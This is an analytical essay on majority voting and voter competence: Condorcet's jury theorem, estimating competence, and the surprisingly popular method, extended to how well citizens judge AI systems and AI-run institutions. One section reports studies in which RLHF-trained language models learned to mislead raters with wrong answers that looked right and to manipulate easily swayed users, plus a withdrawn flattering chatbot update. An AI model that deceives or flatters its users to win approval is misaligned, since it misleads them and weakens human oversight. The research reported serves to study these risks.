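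Egan and Elga (2005), in *I Can't Believe I'm Stupid*, distinguish learning that one's judgment is unreliable, meaning that it tracks the truth poorly, from learning that it is anti-reliable, meaning that it tends to be wrong. They argue that the two call for very different responses, and they prove limits on how far a person can reasonably think herself mistaken about a subject. A walker who learns that her sense of direction is no better than a coin toss should stop relying on it. If she learns that it usually points the wrong way, she should turn round, and then she no longer thinks she is heading the wrong way. She can go on distrusting her first impressions, but she cannot reasonably keep believing that her considered opinion is probably wrong, because that belief gives her a reason to change the opinion.

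Bommarito (2010), in *Rationally self-ascribed anti-expertise*, argues that it can be rational to believe you are usually wrong about a subject, and describes cases in which this belief makes real people more rational. That seems right for people who cannot revise all their opinions at once. A student who has failed three tests in a row may reasonably believe that most of her answers on the fourth are wrong before she knows how to correct them.

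Even so, an electorate is unlikely to correct itself this way. Romaniega Sancho points out that voters would have to know they were below one half and be willing to reverse their votes, whereas experiments usually find that people overestimate their chance of being right. A few such voters would not be enough. If everyone's competence is 0.4 and a share s reverse their votes, average competence becomes 0.4 + 0.2s, which exceeds one half only if more than half of the voters reverse. People can much more easily believe that others are below one half, and the supporters of both sides can believe that about each other.

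### Does ignorance about voters count against majority rule?

Romaniega Sancho asks how likely the jury theorem's conclusion is before anyone has evidence about voters' competence. He draws each voter's competence separately from a distribution with an average of one half, such as one spread evenly from 0 to 1. He then proves that there is zero probability that majority accuracy approaches 1 as the group grows.

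The reason is that the condition Berend and Paroush proved requires (p̄ − 1/2)√n to grow without limit. When competences are drawn independently with an average of one half, p̄ approaches one half just fast enough as voters join to keep this product from growing steadily. If competences are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the majority in a large electorate has an accuracy between about 24% and 76% in roughly two draws out of three, however many voters there are. Including a minority of voters who are always right doesn't solve the problem. If they make up 10% of the electorate and the overall average is one half, the others must average 0.444, which is exactly the level at which the miracle of aggregation fails.

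By symmetry, the probability that majority accuracy approaches zero is also zero. So on this prior, neither the jury theorem nor its reversal describes a large electorate.

The prior favours neither side, but it is a very strong assumption. If a million competences are separate draws from an even spread between 0 and 1, their average almost certainly lies within 0.001 of one half. Someone who knows nothing about voters could not know that. Romaniega Sancho's other theorems show that the result depends entirely on this precision. Large majorities are almost certain to be right if the distribution's average is 0.501, and almost certain to be wrong if it is 0.499.

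Someone who really knows nothing about voters should be unsure even of their average competence. Romaniega Sancho considers the case where all voters share a single competence and every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The jury theorem's conclusion then holds with probability one half. More generally, it holds with probability w, the probability that average competence is above one half.

So not knowing how competent voters are gives us no reason to expect majority rule either to fail or to succeed. Romaniega Sancho is right that anyone who uses the jury theorem to defend a real vote needs evidence that the voters are competent.

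He also proves that weighted voting can succeed where simple majority rule fails, even if no weight is negative. In his scheme every voter keeps a weight of at least 1, and more competent voters get more, up to some maximum. Suppose 90% of voters have a competence of 0.4 and the rest 0.8. The average is 0.44, so a large majority is almost always wrong. If each of the better voters has a weight above 3, the weighted majority of a large electorate is almost always right. The theorem allows for errors in the weights, provided they are small enough. But the weights still have to rise with competence, so whoever sets them must already know which voters are the better ones. (Whether a state should weight votes at all is a separate matter.)

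### Mulligan's search for competence without an answer key

Mulligan claims that a majority can tell whether it is below the threshold. He says a procedure called Q, which Baharad and colleagues developed, can estimate each voter's competence from past ballots alone, without anyone knowing which past decisions were correct.

Mulligan explains the idea with a voter called Smith, who chooses A when the other 120 million voters all choose B. If they judged independently, Smith was probably wrong, and we should slightly lower our estimate of his competence. If the other voters had split evenly, we could infer almost nothing about his competence from his vote.

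Q works much like Dawid and Skene's method. It gives every voter a provisional competence and uses these to calculate how likely each option in each past election was to be correct. It then finds the competences that best fit those probabilities, and repeats both steps with the new competences until they settle.

Mulligan demonstrates this with seven simulated voters whose true competences are 0.25, 0.25, 0.50, 0.50, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.90. In 11 elections, simple majority rule gets six right. Starting from 0.60 for everyone, Q estimates the competences at 0.36, 0.18, 0.45, 0.63, 0.72, 0.81 and 0.99. These estimates give three voters negative weights, and with the votes weighted this way, the group gets all 11 right.

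If the planner had started from 0.40 for everyone, every step would have been a mirror image. Q would have settled on 0.64, 0.82, 0.55, 0.37, 0.28, 0.19 and 0.01, and the group would have got all 11 wrong. The two sets of estimates fit the ballots equally well.

Mulligan explicitly assumes that a unanimous vote is more likely to be right than wrong, and considers this a weak assumption. It rules out the mirror image, but for voters of equal competence it means that pⁿ is larger than (1 − p)ⁿ, which is true only if p is above one half. For such voters, it is therefore the same as Condorcet's own assumption.

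When voters differ in competence, the condition is weaker and requires only that the weights log(p/(1 − p)) add up to more than zero, so one voter with a competence of 0.99 can make up for eleven with 0.4. If an electorate contains a few extremely reliable people, Q can find them even though the average competence is below one half, but the ballots don't show whether the electorate contains such people.

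Mulligan replies that if unanimity among 130 million voters were no sign of truth, there would be no hope for the quality of political decisions. That may be so, but it is a reason to want the assumption to be true, not evidence that it is.

Q also requires voters to err independently, so party loyalty is a serious problem. Suppose 60% of voters follow one party's line 95% of the time, and the other 40% follow the opposite line equally often. Q's estimates of competence would be 0.95 for the larger party's supporters and 0.05 for the smaller party's, but these would reflect party membership rather than competence. Q would then count the smaller party's supporters' votes against the options they chose.

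### Questions with known answers

The ballots leave two possible levels of competence, equally far above and below one half, so very little outside information can settle which is right. If a million voters split 60 to 40 on every question of some kind, and they are equally competent on all of them, then learning the answer to one question shows whether their competence is above or below one half. Knowing how often each answer is true can also be enough. If 95% of a set of pictures show dogs and the workers label only 14% of them as dogs, the workers are reliably wrong.

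One trusted judge can also provide the missing information. Suppose we know that she is right 80% of the time, which is an edge of 0.6, and that a voter agrees with her on 44% of questions. Agreement minus disagreement is −0.12, and dividing this by the judge's edge gives the voter an edge of −0.2, or a competence of 0.4. Caplan used economists in roughly this way. The dispute then becomes whether the judge deserves to be trusted. If she and the voter share a source of error, they will agree too often, and the estimate of the voter's competence will be too high.

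The harder problem is that voters' competence on questions with known answers may differ from their competence on other questions. Questions with universally accepted answers probably tend to have clear evidence. In the example with 40% clear questions, a test made up only of clear ones would put voters' competence at 0.9 without measuring their competence on the misleading ones. A track record of forecasts has the same weakness if conditions change, as they did for the economic advisers of 2007.

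Even a representative sample of questions would have to be large, because each question gives only one result for the majority, however many people vote on it. If the majority is right on 60 of 100 sampled questions, its true success rate could easily be anywhere from 50% to 70%.

### The surprisingly popular answer

Another source of information is what people expect others to say. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, ask whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes because they know it is a large, historic city in that state, but the capital is Harrisburg. Prelec and colleagues ask each person for an answer and a prediction of how many others will say yes. They then choose the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

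Imagine two possible worlds in which people are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. In one, it is the capital, and 90% say yes. In the other, the capital is Harrisburg, and only 60% say yes because some people know this. People know roughly what the vote would be in each world but aren't sure which one they live in, so they predict a yes vote between 60% and 90%. The actual yes vote is 60%, which is lower than they predicted, so the method chooses no.

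The real answers followed this pattern. RetailWire reports that about a third of the MIT students in one group correctly said no, while the group predicted that 23% would.

Confidence can't replace these predictions, as Prelec and colleagues prove with a pair of invented cases in which everyone reasons perfectly. One case concerns whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is.

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
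|---|---|---|
| People who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who say no | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction of the yes vote | 81% | 42% |
| Correct answer | no | yes |

The votes and confidence are identical for both questions, so no rule that uses only these can get both right. The predictions differ because people start with different background knowledge. They think Philadelphia is fairly likely to be a capital, and that nearly everyone would say yes if it were.

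The method still needs an assumption about competence, but a weaker one than the jury theorem's. People must be more likely to say yes when yes is true than when it is false. In the Philadelphia case in the table, 95% would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and 33% say no in the actual world, where it is not. Actual competence is therefore only 0.33, far below the threshold, but average competence across the two worlds is 0.64.

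Even this assumption can fail when people share a false theory. Suppose a harmful drug relieves pain and a helpful one causes it, and patients take relief as a sign that a drug is helping. They will approve of the harmful drug more often than of the helpful one. They also expect a helpful drug to get more approval, so the harmful one will be surprisingly popular.

### How well does it work?

Prelec and colleagues tested the method on 490 items, including state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions judged by dermatologists, and the prices of modern artworks. It made 21.3% fewer errors than majority vote. On the 290 items for which they also measured confidence, it made 35.8% fewer errors than majority vote and 24.2% fewer than a vote weighted by confidence.

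The method cut errors by 48% on state capitals but by only 14% on general knowledge. Every state question asked whether the state's largest city was its capital, so many were misleading in the same way as the Philadelphia question. For the general-knowledge test, the researchers chose questions so that the majority had been wrong on about half of them in a pilot. Both are good tests of whether the method can correct a wrong majority, but they don't show how much it would help on an ordinary mix of questions.

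The artworks are perhaps the most instructive case, because the people who misjudged them were professionals. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of correctly pricing it above $30,000, and the panel's majority vote had a 10% chance. Each professional knew that expensive works are rare and sensibly guessed low, and the vote counted this shared knowledge once for every person. The surprisingly popular method in effect accepted a high price once about 25% of the panel voted for it.

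Later tests on forecasts were less striking. In 2020, Abraham Rutchick and colleagues tried the method on football games, basketball games and the 2018 US midterm elections. They found that it did slightly better than other ways of combining predictions when the forecasters had proven expertise.

Prelec and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't go beyond the information people have. If the available evidence favors the wrong answer, the method will give that answer. The method also fails when everyone would vote the same way whichever answer is true. In the earlier poisoned river example, all the citizens vote no whether or not factory 7 is guilty, and they can predict this perfectly, so no answer is surprisingly popular.

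Using it in a real election would be harder still. Opinion polls tell voters roughly what the result will be, and once everyone's prediction matches the polls, any remaining surprise may reflect polling error more than hidden knowledge. Voters could also lie about their predictions. Suppose 55% vote yes and 45% vote no, and all the no voters predict that nobody else will vote no. If the yes voters honestly predict 45%, the average prediction for no is about 25%, and the no side wins. If the yes voters also lie and predict that everyone else will vote no, the average rises to 55%, and the majority wins. Prelec and colleagues suggest a scoring system that rewards honest answers and accurate predictions. That may work for a paid survey, but many voters would care more about the result than the reward.

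## How well do people judge AI systems whose workings they cannot see?

No published study appears to have measured how accurately citizens judge AI-driven institutions, public or private bodies whose decisions AI systems largely make or prepare. Such a study would have to ask people how well an institution performs and compare their answers with its record. Researchers have instead tested whether people know how AI systems work, can tell a machine's output from a human's, and notice when an AI system is wrong. Pollsters have asked what governments should do about AI, a question with no agreed right answer.

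People's accuracy in judging AI systems ranges from nearly perfect to far below 50%, and it often depends more on the system than on the people judging it. The same people can score well above 50% when a system is right and well below 50% when it is wrong.

### Do people know how a chatbot produces its answers?

*How do people think AI works?* (Mishra, 2026) analyses an August 2025 survey in which the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research asked 2,301 American adults multiple-choice questions about AI. 86% knew that chatbots write and answer questions with text, but few knew what a chatbot does to produce an answer.

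| What the chatbot is doing | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Guessing which words should come next, based on patterns it learned (correct) | 28% |
| Looking up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
| Following a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
| Passing on an answer that a person in the background writes | 6% |

The public did about as well as chance, since random guessing among four options would be right 25% of the time. But its errors were concentrated on the database answer, which drew 45%, when an even split would have given each wrong answer 24%. In a plurality vote among 101 randomly chosen respondents, the database answer would beat the correct one about 98% of the time.

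The correct answer would also have won a public vote on Mishra's other questions. Asked how AI systems learn to write, 39% correctly said that the systems read huge amounts of text, while 33% thought programmers wrote down rules, so the correct answer was the most popular even though most people were wrong. Asked what it means for an AI system to "hallucinate", 51% knew that the system makes things up, and no wrong answer drew more than 21%.

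Using chatbots did not seem to teach people how they work. Among regular users, 27% knew how a chatbot answers a question, while 44% chose the database answer. Users were also slightly less likely than non-users to know about hallucinations (49% versus 52%), although a gap that small could be due to chance.

The answer key is a little harsh, because by 2025 many chatbots could search the web before answering, and a person who had watched one cite a newspaper had some reason to choose the database. That choice is still a mistake, since the chatbot composes its own reply and can misreport what it found, but it is more understandable than it would have been a few years earlier.

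Larger surveys of the public often don't measure accuracy. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026 for *Americans and AI 2026*. In that survey, 48% said they had heard or read a lot about AI, up from 26% in 2022, and 18% said they were extremely or very confident in their ability to use chatbots. Neither figure measures understanding, since a person can hear a lot about chatbots and use them confidently while wrongly believing that chatbots look up their answers.

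Gallup found in 2026 that Americans still think AI performs worse than people on every task it had also asked about in 2023, such as driving a car. Gallup did not check whether these opinions were correct, though some could be checked, for example by comparing the crash rates of automated taxis and human drivers. Checking them would be complicated because the right answers can change. AI systems improved quickly over those three years, but the share of people who think AI is worse fell by no more than seven points on any task, so some people could still hold an opinion that was correct in 2023 but has since become wrong.

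Even a perfect score on a test of how chatbots work would be weak evidence of how well someone judges an institution that uses AI. A voter can learn that a benefits agency rejects too many valid claims without knowing how its software reaches a decision, just as passengers can tell whether the buses run on time without knowing how an engine works.

Understanding how a system works matters more when voters have to predict what it will do next. Suppose the agency's system wrongly rejects a widow's claim. Someone who thinks it looks up answers in a database will expect the agency to fix the problem by correcting her record. But if the system has learned a faulty pattern, it will go on rejecting similar claims. Mishra suggests that people trust chatbots too much because they think chatbots look up answers in a database. This is plausible, but he reports no survey results that link that belief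 to how much anyone trusted an answer.

### Can people tell a machine from a human?

In a Turing test, a judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran one in 2025 with 284 people, a mix of students and paid online participants. Each judge talked to a human and an AI system at the same time for five minutes. A judge who guessed at random would be right half the time.

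| AI system | Judges who identified the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79% |
| ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s | 77% |
| GPT-4.5 | 64% |
| Llama 3.1, told to play a character | 44% |
| GPT-4.5, told to play a character | 27% |

The character was a young, rather introverted person who knew internet slang. When GPT-4.5 was instructed to play this character, it seemed more human to the judges than the humans did, and the judges' competence fell from 0.64 to 0.27. If 101 independent judges had voted on each conversation at these rates, their majority would almost always have been right about GPT-4.5 without the character and almost always wrong with it. The judges came from the same groups in both cases and could not see the instructions.

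The psychologist Elizabeth Miller and colleagues found a similar result with faces in a 2023 study. They showed 124 people equal numbers of real and AI-generated faces of white adults. Participants judged the AI faces to be human 66% of the time and the real faces only 51%. The people who made the most mistakes tended to be the most confident.

A general tendency to call faces human could not have produced this. When half the faces are real, a person's overall accuracy is

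1/2 + (h − a)/2,

where h is the probability of calling a real face human and a is the probability of calling an AI face human. Someone who calls every face human is right half the time, and so is someone who pays no attention. Accuracy falls below one half only if a is larger than h. In this study it was about 42.5%, so the participants must have picked up on real differences between the faces and read them the wrong way round. The AI faces were more average and better proportioned than the real ones, which many people took as signs of a real person.

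The same formula shows why some striking figures call for caution. In 2025, Katie Gray and colleagues reported that people of ordinary ability recognised only 31% of AI-generated faces, and that five minutes of training raised this to 51%. These figures cover only the AI faces. A person who rarely calls any face artificial will miss most of the fakes but be right about most of the real faces, and may do no worse than chance overall.

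Brian Porter and Edouard Machery (2024) asked 1,634 people, most of them not poetry experts, to judge whether each of ten poems was written by a person or by AI. Half the poems were by a well-known poet and half were by ChatGPT in that poet's style. Overall, the readers were right 46.6% of the time, slightly less than half. Porter and Machery suggest that they liked the simpler AI poems better and took the difficulty of the real ones as a sign that a machine had written them.

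In 2023, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues studied the clues people use to tell AI-written text from human writing, using short self-descriptions of the kind found on dating or job sites. Participants associated the first person, contractions and talk of family with human authors, although these features were poor guides. When the researchers selected AI-written texts that had more of these features, people judged them to be human more often than texts that humans had written. Anyone who knows which clues people rely on can therefore push their competence below one half.

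These results are among the worst in the field, and people usually do better. Alexander Diel and colleagues (2024) combined 56 papers on whether people can detect artificial images, video, audio and text, and found an average accuracy of about 56%, which was not clearly better than guessing. Most people therefore seem to be close to the 50% threshold at detecting AI-generated material, and can fall on either side of it depending on which fakes they see.

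Regular use of chatbots can evidently teach people to recognize AI writing far more accurately than chance, though it may not teach them how chatbots work. Jenna Russell and colleagues (2025) asked people who often use chatbots for writing whether each of 300 articles was written by a human or by AI. The majority vote of five such people was wrong about only one article. By Condorcet's formula, five independent judges would do that well if each were right about 93% of the time. People who rarely used chatbots for writing did little better than chance on the same kind of task.

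Voters judging an institution seldom have to tell whether a person or a machine produced something. When an agency sends a letter refusing a disability payment, they need to know whether the refusal is correct, and both officials and machines can get that wrong. The detection studies are relevant to voters mainly as evidence about the clues people use. A well-written letter that addressed the claimant's circumstances used to be a sign that an official had read the file. An AI system can write one for every claimant at almost no cost, so voters who still rely on that sign may think better of an agency that has stopped reading the files.

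### What happens when the AI is wrong?

Experiments on AI advice come closer to a voter's task, because participants decide whether an AI system has given the right answer. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) used seven puzzles that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

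In their first experiment, Shaw and Nave had 359 people solve such puzzles in a laboratory and let two thirds of them consult a chatbot. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to give the right answer to a random half of the puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to the rest, with a short justification each time. People typed their own answers, so guessing had no fixed chance of being right. In a later experiment with 450 people, the researchers offered some of them money for correct answers and told those people after each puzzle whether they had been right.

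| Percentage correct | Without AI | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8 | 71.0 | 31.5 |
| Later experiment, no reward or feedback | 42.4 | 68.5 | 30.7 |
| Later experiment, reward and feedback | 64.2 | 81.0 | 45.5 |

People in the first experiment consulted the chatbot on just over half the puzzles. When they did, they accepted 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. If we treat accepting an answer as judging it correct, their competence was 0.93 when the chatbot was right and 0.20 when it was wrong.

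These two levels of specific competence matter more than their average. If a chatbot is right 95% of the time and people accept its answers at these rates, they judge it correctly 89% of the time. But a large majority of them would approve each answer, including the wrong ones, so majority approval would be no evidence that a particular answer was right.

Shaw and Nave call this behaviour cognitive surrender, in which people adopt an AI system's answer with little scrutiny instead of working out their own. They describe AI as a third system of thought beside intuition and deliberation, and Wharton Executive Education (2026) says it influences today's decisions as much as the other two. The experiments support only the more modest claim that people used the chatbot often and seldom overruled it, which could also happen with a calculator or a knowledgeable friend.

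People also had reason to accept the advice. Although the chatbot was wrong half the time in this experiment, people who had it averaged about 51%, compared with 46% for those without it. Based on the figures in the first row, having the chatbot helps if it is right more than about 36% of the time, because (45.8 − 31.5)/(71.0 − 31.5) is 0.36. Outside the laboratory, a good chatbot is right about such puzzles far more than half the time.

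The danger is greater for a group because its members may all receive the same wrong answer. Shaw and Nave randomly chose which puzzles the chatbot got wrong for each person, so different participants' errors did not coincide. But a popular chatbot can give millions of people the same mistaken account of a ballot measure, and it then has the same effect as the opinion leader in the earlier model.

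The fall from 45.8% to 31.5% is consistent with people copying the wrong answer 31% of the time and otherwise doing as well as people without the chatbot. If voters on a yes-or-no question copied a mistaken chatbot at that rate, the majority would choose the wrong answer unless voters were right more than 73% of the time when judging for themselves.

Rewards and feedback raised the share of the AI's wrong answers that people rejected from 20% to 42%. Even so, people who received wrong advice were right only 45.5% of the time, compared with 64.2% for people who had the same rewards but no AI. Voters get neither the money nor the feedback, and they do face time pressure, which lowered accuracy in a third experiment. People who used the chatbot at least twice were right on 20% of the puzzles it got wrong, but on only 12% when they had 30 seconds for each puzzle.

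### People stop saying "I don't know"

Voters who know little can help by abstaining, as in McMurray's model. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, found that AI advice makes people much less willing to abstain from answering quiz questions.

In five experiments, researchers asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and always let them decline to answer. The chatbot in the study almost always got these questions wrong. In one experiment, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the time, while those who could consult it declined 3% of the time. In another, people with AI were right less often than those without it (10% versus 28% of the time) but were more confident on average (76 versus 30 out of 100).

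Paying people ten cents for a right answer and charging them ten cents for a wrong one made them consult the chatbot less and answer more accurately, but did little to reverse the drop in "I don't know" answers. In the last experiment, the advice appeared on the screen whether or not people wanted it, as AI summaries now do in search engines. Only 1% of answers were "I don't know" when no money was at stake and 7% when it was, compared with 35% and 39% without AI.

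Marcoccia and colleagues chose the questions to elicit bad advice, so their results don't show how often chatbots are wrong. The newer models they tried on some of the questions often answered correctly, but all of them failed on the hardest one.

A vote could be reversed if uninformed people stopped abstaining. Suppose 60% of citizens know something about a yes-or-no question and are right 60% of the time, while the other 40% know nothing and stay at home. For every hundred citizens, the right option wins by 36 votes to 24. Now suppose the other 40% ask a chatbot that is wrong, and 80% of them vote as it suggests while the rest vote the other way. The right option loses by 56 votes to 44. If the chatbot is right, the right option wins by 68 votes to 32, a larger majority than when the uninformed stayed at home.

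### Do explanations help people catch mistakes?

If people follow wrong advice because they can't see how an AI system reached it, an explanation might help. The evidence is mixed, and the benefit depends on whether the explanation makes the answer easier to check.

Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) had people classify product reviews and answer questions from a law school admission test, with help from an AI system that was about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the system's recommendations, whether right or wrong, so they raised competence when the system was right and lowered it when it was wrong. The chatbot in Shaw and Nave's study also justified its wrong answers, and people accepted four out of five.

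In several experiments by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021), about 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a simple formula. Some could see how much the formula added for each bathroom or square foot, while others saw only its predictions. Those who could see the formula were better at predicting its output, but no better at deciding when to follow it. They were also worse at noticing its large mistakes on unusual apartments, apparently because the extra detail distracted them.

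That result suggests that opening up an AI system may not be enough to make the public a good judge of it. The apartment buyers got better at understanding what the system would do but worse at recognising when it was wrong. Voters judging an institution need the second skill more.

Explanations did reduce reliance on wrong advice in a 2023 study by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which participants had to find the exit of a maze and an AI system suggested one. Tracing the route from scratch takes effort in a difficult maze, so people tended to accept the suggestion. They caught more of the errors when an explanation made the suggestion much easier to check. This fits the earlier finding that talking helps a group when somebody can prove the answer, but not when everyone is comparing crooked lines by eye.

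Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) reviewed 106 experiments in which people and AI systems worked together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, and explanations had no clear effect on this. This suggests that people could not reliably tell when the AI was right, because if they could, they would have followed it in those cases, relied on themselves in the others, and done better than either alone.

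An institution's decisions are often hard to check, more like estimates of apartment prices than solutions to mazes. A claimant who is told "we refused your claim because your income was above the limit" can check that explanation because she knows her income. But when the explanation is that a system judged a prisoner likely to reoffend, the public has no comparable fact to check.

### Systems that learn what people will accept

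In the experiments above, researchers decided when the AI would be wrong. More troublingly, an AI system might learn which wrong answers people fail to notice. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, 2024) tested this possibility. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a language model to produce answers that people rate highly.

People had three to ten minutes to decide whether a model's answers were correct. Some answers were about long texts, and others were computer programs. Nobody had told the models to mislead anyone, but their training rewarded approval, which wrong answers also earned when they looked right. After this training, the models were no better at the tasks, but people approved of their answers more often. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for questions about texts and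 18 points for programs.

Those models are old and the groups of raters were small, so the exact figures matter less than the mechanism. Marcus Williams and colleagues found the same mechanism later in 2024, when they trained models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were easy to manipulate, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving well towards the rest. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model flatter its users. The company said it had given too much weight to users' short-term feedback.

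This may be the most relevant reliance study for voters. An institution gains from public approval, an incentive that was absent from the puzzles in Shaw and Nave's experiments. Suppose an agency adjusts its AI system every month to reduce complaints. Complaints will fall if the system makes fewer mistakes, but also if it writes refusals that people are less likely to question. If the second is easier to achieve, the public's competence at judging the agency will fall even though the public has not changed.

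### From single answers to an institution's record

Participants in all of these experiments judged one answer at a time, whereas a voter has to judge thousands of decisions, most of which she never sees.

Suppose clerks at a benefits agency used to reject 4% of valid claims, and a new AI system rejects 10%. Each citizen knows of five valid claims and can tell whether the agency handled each one correctly. She concludes that the service has got worse if at least one of the five was rejected. The probability of that is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, so about 59% of citizens will say that nothing is wrong.

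If the new system had been as good as the clerks, about 82% of citizens would have correctly said so. A large majority therefore approves of the agency in both cases. Citizens' competence at judging whether the service has got worse is 0.82 when it has not and 0.41 when it has, even though no citizen has misjudged a claim she knows of.

The experiments on faulty advice suggest that real citizens would do worse, because they would also accept some of the wrongful rejections as correct. But the example shows that a majority vote can miss information that citizens have. The share who know of a wrongful rejection rises from 18% to 41% when the system is bad, a change that a survey about people's experiences could easily detect.

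### What a poll about pausing AI can measure

Voters may also have to decide how governments should regulate AI systems. In September 2026, the polling firm Public First asked adults in six countries such a question for the news organisation Politico. According to Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*, they chose between pausing further development to reduce the risks, because AI is already good enough, and continuing it to gain significant benefits.

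Support for a pause ranged from 45% in Germany to 51% in the United Kingdom. Between 30% and 40% in each country preferred to continue. The firm questioned more than 2,000 people in each country, so the margin of error was about two percentage points.

Digi24 reported that a majority supported a pause, while To Pontiki's *Η ανησυχία για την AI εξαπλώνεται σε όλο τον κόσμο* (2026) more accurately reported a plurality. Support reached one half only in the United Kingdom, and the margin of error is too large to show whether true support exceeded half.

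It is much harder to tell whether these people were right than to count them. About half of the British respondents answered correctly if a pause is the better policy, but fewer than 40% did if continuing is better. As with any vote, the count does not show which policy is better. AIPI's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) makes the same point about its own survey of American voters, which it presents as a record of where they stand while the dispute over AI's risks and benefits remains open.

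Experts also cannot supply the answer the way economists did for Caplan. AI experts disagree strongly about how dangerous AI is and how soon it might become dangerous. Even if the experts agreed, people could still want different policies because they differ over how much risk is worth taking.

The wording also affects how many people support a pause. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports that 67% of Americans surveyed in the summer of 2025 favoured a temporary pause on systems that can outperform humans at most tasks, until stronger regulations are in place, while 16% were opposed. The question mentioned that some experts had proposed a pause but didn't mention any benefits that a pause would delay. If a pause is right, the American public's competence is 0.67 on this wording and about one half on the other, so it makes little sense to describe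 its competence on "the question of a pause" without specifying the wording.

The same is true of fear. More than half the respondents in each of the six countries told Public First that there was at least a "moderate" risk of AI destroying humanity. But when YouGov's *English speaking western countries more negative about AI than western Europeans* asked people in several Western countries to choose the three most likely causes of human extinction from a list, only 9% to 16% included AI, while more than half included nuclear war. The two results are compatible, since a person can think that AI is a moderate risk and that three other causes are more likely. They also can't be scored for accuracy, because "moderate" doesn't correspond to any particular probability.

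Other recent polls describe public opinion on AI but don't make it easier to tell whether that opinion is correct. *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (Fortune, 2026) reports that nearly two thirds of Americans are uneasy about the pace of development. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that eight in ten want the government to prioritize protecting workers and keeping AI under human control. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that positive feelings about AI were more common than negative ones in 34 of the 37 countries where Gallup asked. These findings don't contradict each other, because people can like a technology and still want it to slow down.

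Some critics argue that the public lacks the experience to judge AI. Magyar Nemzet's *Itt a felmérés* (2026) quotes Neil Chilson, who works on AI policy at the Abundance Institute, as saying that fear has run ahead of experience. A third of the respondents in the Politico poll had never or hardly ever used AI tools. This objection would be stronger if users clearly understood AI better than non-users, but regular users in the Searchlight survey were no more likely to know how a chatbot produces its answers. Experience with a chatbot is also a weak guide to what more powerful systems might do.

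Some questions in the decision do have right answers, such as whether other countries would keep developing AI during a pause, or whether a pause would delay a particular medical treatment. Researchers could ask citizens to predict these outcomes and score the predictions later, at least for the policy that a government adopts.

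## What happens to majority control as institutions become harder to understand?

The worry that majorities will lose control of AI-driven institutions rests on a chain of five claims:

1. AI systems take over more of the work of governments and companies.
2. Citizens understand less and less of how these institutions reach their decisions, so the comprehension gap grows.
3. Citizens who understand less judge the institutions less accurately, so their competence falls.
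4. On some important questions, competence falls to the threshold or below it.
5. Votes then stop steering the institutions towards what would serve the citizens.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their institutions without any AI system seizing power. Companies and states that keep humans in charge would fall behind rivals that hand decisions to faster and cheaper machines, so each has a reason to hand over a little more.

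Kulveit and colleagues expect citizens to find an AI-driven government harder to understand and criticise. Parliament can question a human official, but how an AI system reaches a decision may be too complex for people to review, and reviewers may need another AI system to help them. In the extreme case, AI systems would write and interpret laws that nobody could understand without AI assistance. They propose tracking the complexity of legislation as a rough measure of how well people can still understand it.

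But their main argument is that states have had to listen to citizens partly because they depend on them for taxes, soldiers, officials and everyday compliance. Governments funded mainly by oil tend to be less responsive, and a government funded mainly by taxes on AI companies might become less responsive too. Voters could lose control of the real decisions even if elections continued and they chose well.

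That argument doesn't depend on how accurately voters judge. The claims that competence falls and that it reaches the threshold come from combining the argument with the jury theorem. They add a separate danger to Kulveit and colleagues' scenario of a state that ignores voters, which is that the state obeys voters who choose badly because they can't tell what the institution is doing. The two dangers could reinforce each other, since voters who don't understand an institution are less likely to notice that it has stopped obeying them.

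Both scenarios are forecasts. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalls, or governments limit what they delegate, the comprehension gap may stop growing.

### If voters end up guessing

Citizens who have no idea how well an institution works may guess. Their competence is then one half, and the result of a large vote is random, so a small group can easily change it.

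Imagine a million people who each vote independently by tossing a coin. On average neither option leads, and the standard deviation of the lead is 1,000 votes. Now add a bloc of 2,000 people who all vote for option A. Option A loses only if the coin-tossers give option B a lead of more than 2,000 votes, or two standard deviations, which happens about 2% of the time. Option A therefore wins about 98% of the time, although the bloc makes up only 0.2% of the voters.

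An even smaller share of voters can tip a larger electorate, because the lead that arises by chance grows only with the square root of the number of voters. Among 100 million coin-tossers, 20,000 people voting together, or 0.02% of the total, would win 98% of the time.

Even slight competence is a strong defence against such a bloc. If each of the million voters is right 51% of the time, the correct option leads by 20,000 votes on average, so a bloc backing the wrong option needs about 22,000 members to win 98% of the time. If each voter is right 55% of the time, the bloc needs about 102,000.

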